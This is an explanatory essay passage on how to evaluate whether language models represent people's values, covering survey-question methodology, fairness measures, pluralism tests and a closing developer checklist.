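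Tan and colleagues conclude that training narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups but widened the gap in the size of errors. They measure each gap as the difference between the highest and lowest figures, divided by the highest. For errors, this rose from 0.280 to 0.336 on average. But a relative gap can grow even when every group is better off and the absolute gap has shrunk, as happened among the thirteen groups by age and ethnicity. The largest and smallest errors were 0.081 apart before training and 0.070 apart afterwards, while the relative gap rose from 26% to 33%. Older Malays therefore got better predictions, and their errors moved slightly closer to those of young Chinese people in absolute terms but became a larger multiple of them. A developer who reports only one of these gaps can make the same results look more or less fair.

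### Why survey answers can mislead

All of these results depend on asking a model survey questions, and the method of asking can matter more than the choice of model. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey. He varied whether a model gave only a number or reasoned first, and whether the program always took the most likely next word or sampled among likely ones. The table gives Mistral's results in English as the average squared difference from Americans' mean answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

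| How Mistral answered | Difference from Americans |
|---|---|
| Number only, most likely words | 0.094 |
| Number only, sampled words | 0.041 |
| Reasoning first, most likely words | 0.188 |
| Reasoning first, sampled words | 0.022 |

For comparison, the difference between Americans and Britons is 0.009, and the difference between Germans and Iranians is 0.069. Depending on the method, the same model is either fairly close to Americans or much further from them than Germans are from Iranians. Libovický recommends letting models reason, sampling at least 100 times and using several measures. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed took 1 to 10 samples.

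Even the best result in the table has a problem, which shows up in how answers to different questions are linked. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society, for instance, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated these links across human respondents and across runs of each model. For Mistral's best setting, the pattern of links was 1.62 away from the American pattern, while the patterns of any two countries were only 0.64 to 0.95 apart. The model's answers were linked too rigidly, as if everyone who held one view also held a fixed set of others. A population simulated this way would leave out the woman who values both ambition and duty to parents.

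Part of this rigidity may come from how the test was set up. Each run put all the questions in a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, and that the effect differs between models, releases and system prompts. Developers should therefore reorder the questions and check that the results hold, and do the same with the answer options. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), reversing written-out options generally made less difference than numbering them.

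More basically, survey answers may not predict what people or models do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built 15,000 questions from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offers four actions, which express different values from Schwartz's set of ten. Ten models and 47 Americans answered some or all of the questions and also completed Schwartz's 40-portrait questionnaire. The correlation between the values they endorsed in the questionnaire and those behind their chosen actions was only about 0.4 for people and about 0.3 for models. Rewording the instructions also changed the models' questionnaire scores more (by 9.3% on average) than their choices of action (2.5%).

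Some of the mismatch for people is noise, since they gave the same answer to a repeated scenario only 69% of the time. They were also choosing actions on a screen rather than taking them, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reviews studies in which people's real moral decisions often differed strongly from their answers about hypothetical ones.

In the same experiment, the models' choices of action correlated with the average of the human choices at 0.99. The models' choices also correlated with each other at 0.99 to 1.00, while the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. A model can therefore match people's average priorities almost exactly and still have the opposite priorities to some of them.

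Models' descriptions of themselves can be even less informative. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between pairs of values, then gave them dilemmas involving the same values. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 when asked directly, but it ranked first in their choices in the dilemmas. The dilemmas were about AI systems in risky situations, so the two rankings might be closer in everyday advice. But a developer who wants to know how a model will advise the woman should ask it for advice rather than ask what it values.

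### Comparing what people and models write

Open-ended tests let people answer in their own words instead of choosing from fixed options. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) compared the morals that people and language models drew from the same stories. For example, one reader of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share. The study used summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, translated into 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each story in each language, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same task and were told to answer as a native speaker from the country in question. A program then measured how similar the morals were in meaning.

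The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to individual people's morals than people's were to each other. A model can get this result just by always staying in the middle, so it doesn't show that the models did better than people. If two people stand at 0 and 10 on a line, they are 10 apart, but a model at 5 is only 5 from each. Consistent with this, the two models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals.

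The study is stronger evidence that models lack variety than that they erase cultures. People who shared a language wrote only marginally more similar morals than people who didn't (0.011 above a similarity of 0.42), and this difference was not quite statistically significant. Most of the variety came from differences between individuals. The researchers also discarded about 12% of the human morals because they closely resembled the models' and might have come from AI. This could exaggerate the gap between people and models, though the main results held when the discarded morals were put back.

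Readers from the same 14 backgrounds then chose between pairs of morals for a story, and they preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison. They also slightly preferred human morals from their own culture to those from elsewhere. Approval therefore doesn't show that people are represented, because a well-written, widely acceptable answer can please nearly everyone and still omit what many of them would have written.

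An open-ended test also needs a human baseline, because a second group of people won't reproduce everything the first group wrote. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, split human responses into two equal samples and counted a response in one as covered if the other contained a response close to it in meaning. They then replaced the second sample with the same number of model responses. People covered about 89% of each other's responses. Five small models covered between 35% and 47% on average, depending on the task, and fell furthest behind on unusual responses. The tasks were creative, such as inventing uses for a rope and writing fan fiction, but a developer could use the same method to test advice.

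A model can mention the topics people raise but miss many of their views. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and models. The best model mentioned 98% of the topics that people raised, but all the models covered far fewer of the perspectives that combine these topics. Similarly, a model might mention the woman's career, her parents and her brother without expressing the view that she may leave because it is her brother's turn.

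### Can Schwartz's categories check a design that avoids them?

Researchers often return to Schwartz's ten values to evaluate a system, even one built from people's own words. Wu and Piper, whose results show what can go wrong, had two models label every moral with any of these values it expressed.

| Morals that fit none of the ten values | Written by people | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
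| Labelled by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

The two labelling models disagree widely about how much falls outside Schwartz's ten values, so the results don't establish that those values miss a third of human thought. But with either labelling model, morals written by people were far more likely than those written by language models to fit none of the ten. One person wrote that fate always finds you, which is hard to place among them. A check based on Schwartz's values would leave out more of what people wrote than of what models wrote, and could give the false impression that the models express a fuller set of values.

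Tests with fixed options carry the same risk. In the study by Huang and colleagues, every available action expressed one of Schwartz's values, so people who would have acted for some other reason still had to choose one of those actions.

Developers can check a model against Schwartz's categories and keep the design framework-free, as long as they use the results only to describe it. The woman's paragraph is still in her own words, and the model receives it unchanged. The categories become a framework when developers act on the scores, for example by choosing the version of a model that best matches on the ten values or by training on that match. The model is then fitted to the categories, and anything in the paragraph that fits none of them stops mattering. Developers can report how many human answers fit no category, and choose between versions using a test in which people judge the model's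 answers by their own standards.

### Accurate prediction and fair treatment

A model may predict a group's answers perfectly and still treat its members badly. If 60% of people in the woman's country think she should stay, a model that tells every woman to stay uses an accurate statistic unfairly. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. Tan and colleagues also warn that a model optimised with their own method for a subgroup's most common answer could treat membership as if it determined what a person thinks.

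In the same study, some of the models initially refused to answer a few of the survey's questions, mostly about whether things such as homosexuality or domestic violence can be justified. Training largely removed these refusals. This helps researchers who want to estimate opinion, but it would be dangerous in a model that gives advice, because a woman who asks for help with a violent husband should get the same protection whatever her neighbours think about violence.

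Fair treatment also depends on the process. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that researchers must evaluate pluralism in outcomes separately from pluralism in procedures. A company could predict a community's views correctly and still treat its members unfairly by not consulting them or giving them a way to object. Researchers also need to check accuracy after a well-run consultation, because consulting people doesn't guarantee that a model will represent their views correctly.

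### Do people recognise themselves?

Fair treatment includes asking people whether the result fits them. Yun and colleagues asked the 20 participants in their companion-bot study. For each participant, a model wrote four sets of answers to five questions on subjects such as wealth and community. Two sets were written as the participant, one based on the chats and the other on the participant's Schwartz scores. The other two were written as someone with the opposite values and as a random persona. Participants rated the answers without knowing which was which, on a scale that the researchers converted to percentages, from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me").

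| Basis of the answers | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77% |
| The person's Schwartz scores | 73% |
| A random persona | 51% |
| The opposite of the person's values | 35% |

This is the most direct comparison so far between a framework and people's own words, and the two scored nearly the same. With 20 people, a difference of four points means little. The chats also contained facts about participants' lives and showed their writing style, which could make an answer sound like a participant without representing their values any better. A random persona scored 51%, so a rating of 60% is less encouraging than it might seem without that comparison.

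Participants in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) distinguished between an accurate portrait of their values and a complete one. One compared the system's inferences to the moon, because people only ever see one side of it. Five of the 20 participants preferred the AI's chart of their values to the one based on their own questionnaire answers. The AI's chart may have captured something they had missed, or the AI's explanations may have persuaded them. Their preference doesn't show which happened, so developers should also test the chart on choices that neither the model nor the person has discussed.

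### Which standard of fairness?

Some groups will always get better results than others, and reasonable standards conflict on what to do about it. Suppose 90% of users belong to a majority and 10% to a minority, and a developer can release one of three models.

| | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 50% | 77% |
| Model 2 | 70% | 62% | 69% |
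| Model 3 | 58% | 58% | 58% |

If each group counts in proportion to its size, the developer should choose model 1. Under a rule that protects the worst-served group, model 2 is best, because its lowest figure, 62%, is higher than the lowest figure for either of the other models. Under a strict rule of equal accuracy, model 3 is best, even though both groups do better with model 2.

Equal accuracy across groups is therefore a poor target, but a large gap is a useful warning. When accuracy is far lower for one group, the developer should find out why and raise it without lowering accuracy for the others.

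Proportional weight suits a model that estimates public opinion, since the estimate should reflect how many people hold each view. It is less suitable for a model that gives advice, because someone who gets bad advice gains nothing from the model's success with other people, and a small group could get bad advice indefinitely without much effect on the average. Giving every group equal weight is a possible compromise, but it makes the result depend on how the developer draws the groups, since splitting one group into two doubles its weight relative to the others.

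For advice, protecting the worst-served group is the best default, because people in that group have the most to gain and are the easiest to overlook. But the lowest accuracy figure is partly due to chance. If a model's true accuracy were 62% for each of thirteen groups, and each group had 214 independent questions, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be 5 or 6 points below the rest. In the Singapore study, accuracy for older Malays was about 7 points below the average of the thirteen groups. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this, since accuracy for Malay and Indian groups tended to be low before training too, but a developer should confirm such a result on new questions before redesigning a model because of it.

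### A short checklist

Before claiming that a model represents people's values, a developer should be able to answer these questions:

- What should the model do with disagreement, and whose judgements define success? How did those people come to take part?
- How many people are in each group, and how uncertain are the figures for the smallest ones?
- What are the results for each group as well as the average, in both absolute and relative terms? Has the model erased any answer that real people give?
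- Do the results survive new wording, a different order of questions and options, and at least 100 runs?
- How well does a simple alternative do, such as the most common answer, a stranger's profile or a second sample of people?
- Has anyone tested the model on the task it will perform, with answers in people's own words?
- If the test uses a framework, how many human answers fit none of its categories, and has anyone trained or selected the model on the scores?
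- Do the people concerned recognise themselves, and what can they do if they don't?
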